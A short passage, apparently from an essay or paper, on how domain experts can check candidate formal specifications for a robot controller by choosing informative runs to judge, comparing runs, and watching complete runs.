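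The choice of runs affects how likely the expert is to find an error in a formula. If a formula is too weak and 5% of the runs it accepts are wrong, ten accepted runs chosen at random will include a wrong one only about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. More useful choices are runs that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects, and runs that barely satisfy or barely break a constraint. The expert should judge both accepted and rejected runs, to catch formulas that are too weak or too strong.

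Some of these questions have no clear answer, such as whether 79% of the steps counts as "mostly". The expert also needs to know which requirement a question is about, because a run can satisfy one requirement and break another. People tend to approve what they are shown, so it may be more effective to ask which of two runs is better than to ask whether one is acceptable. Siu and colleagues suggest something similar for specifications.

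Comparing formulas can't reveal a requirement that all of them leave out, so experts should also watch complete runs of the finished controller. The farmer who asked for a 300-foot row of seeds would probably have noticed on a map that the robot was about to leave the field.
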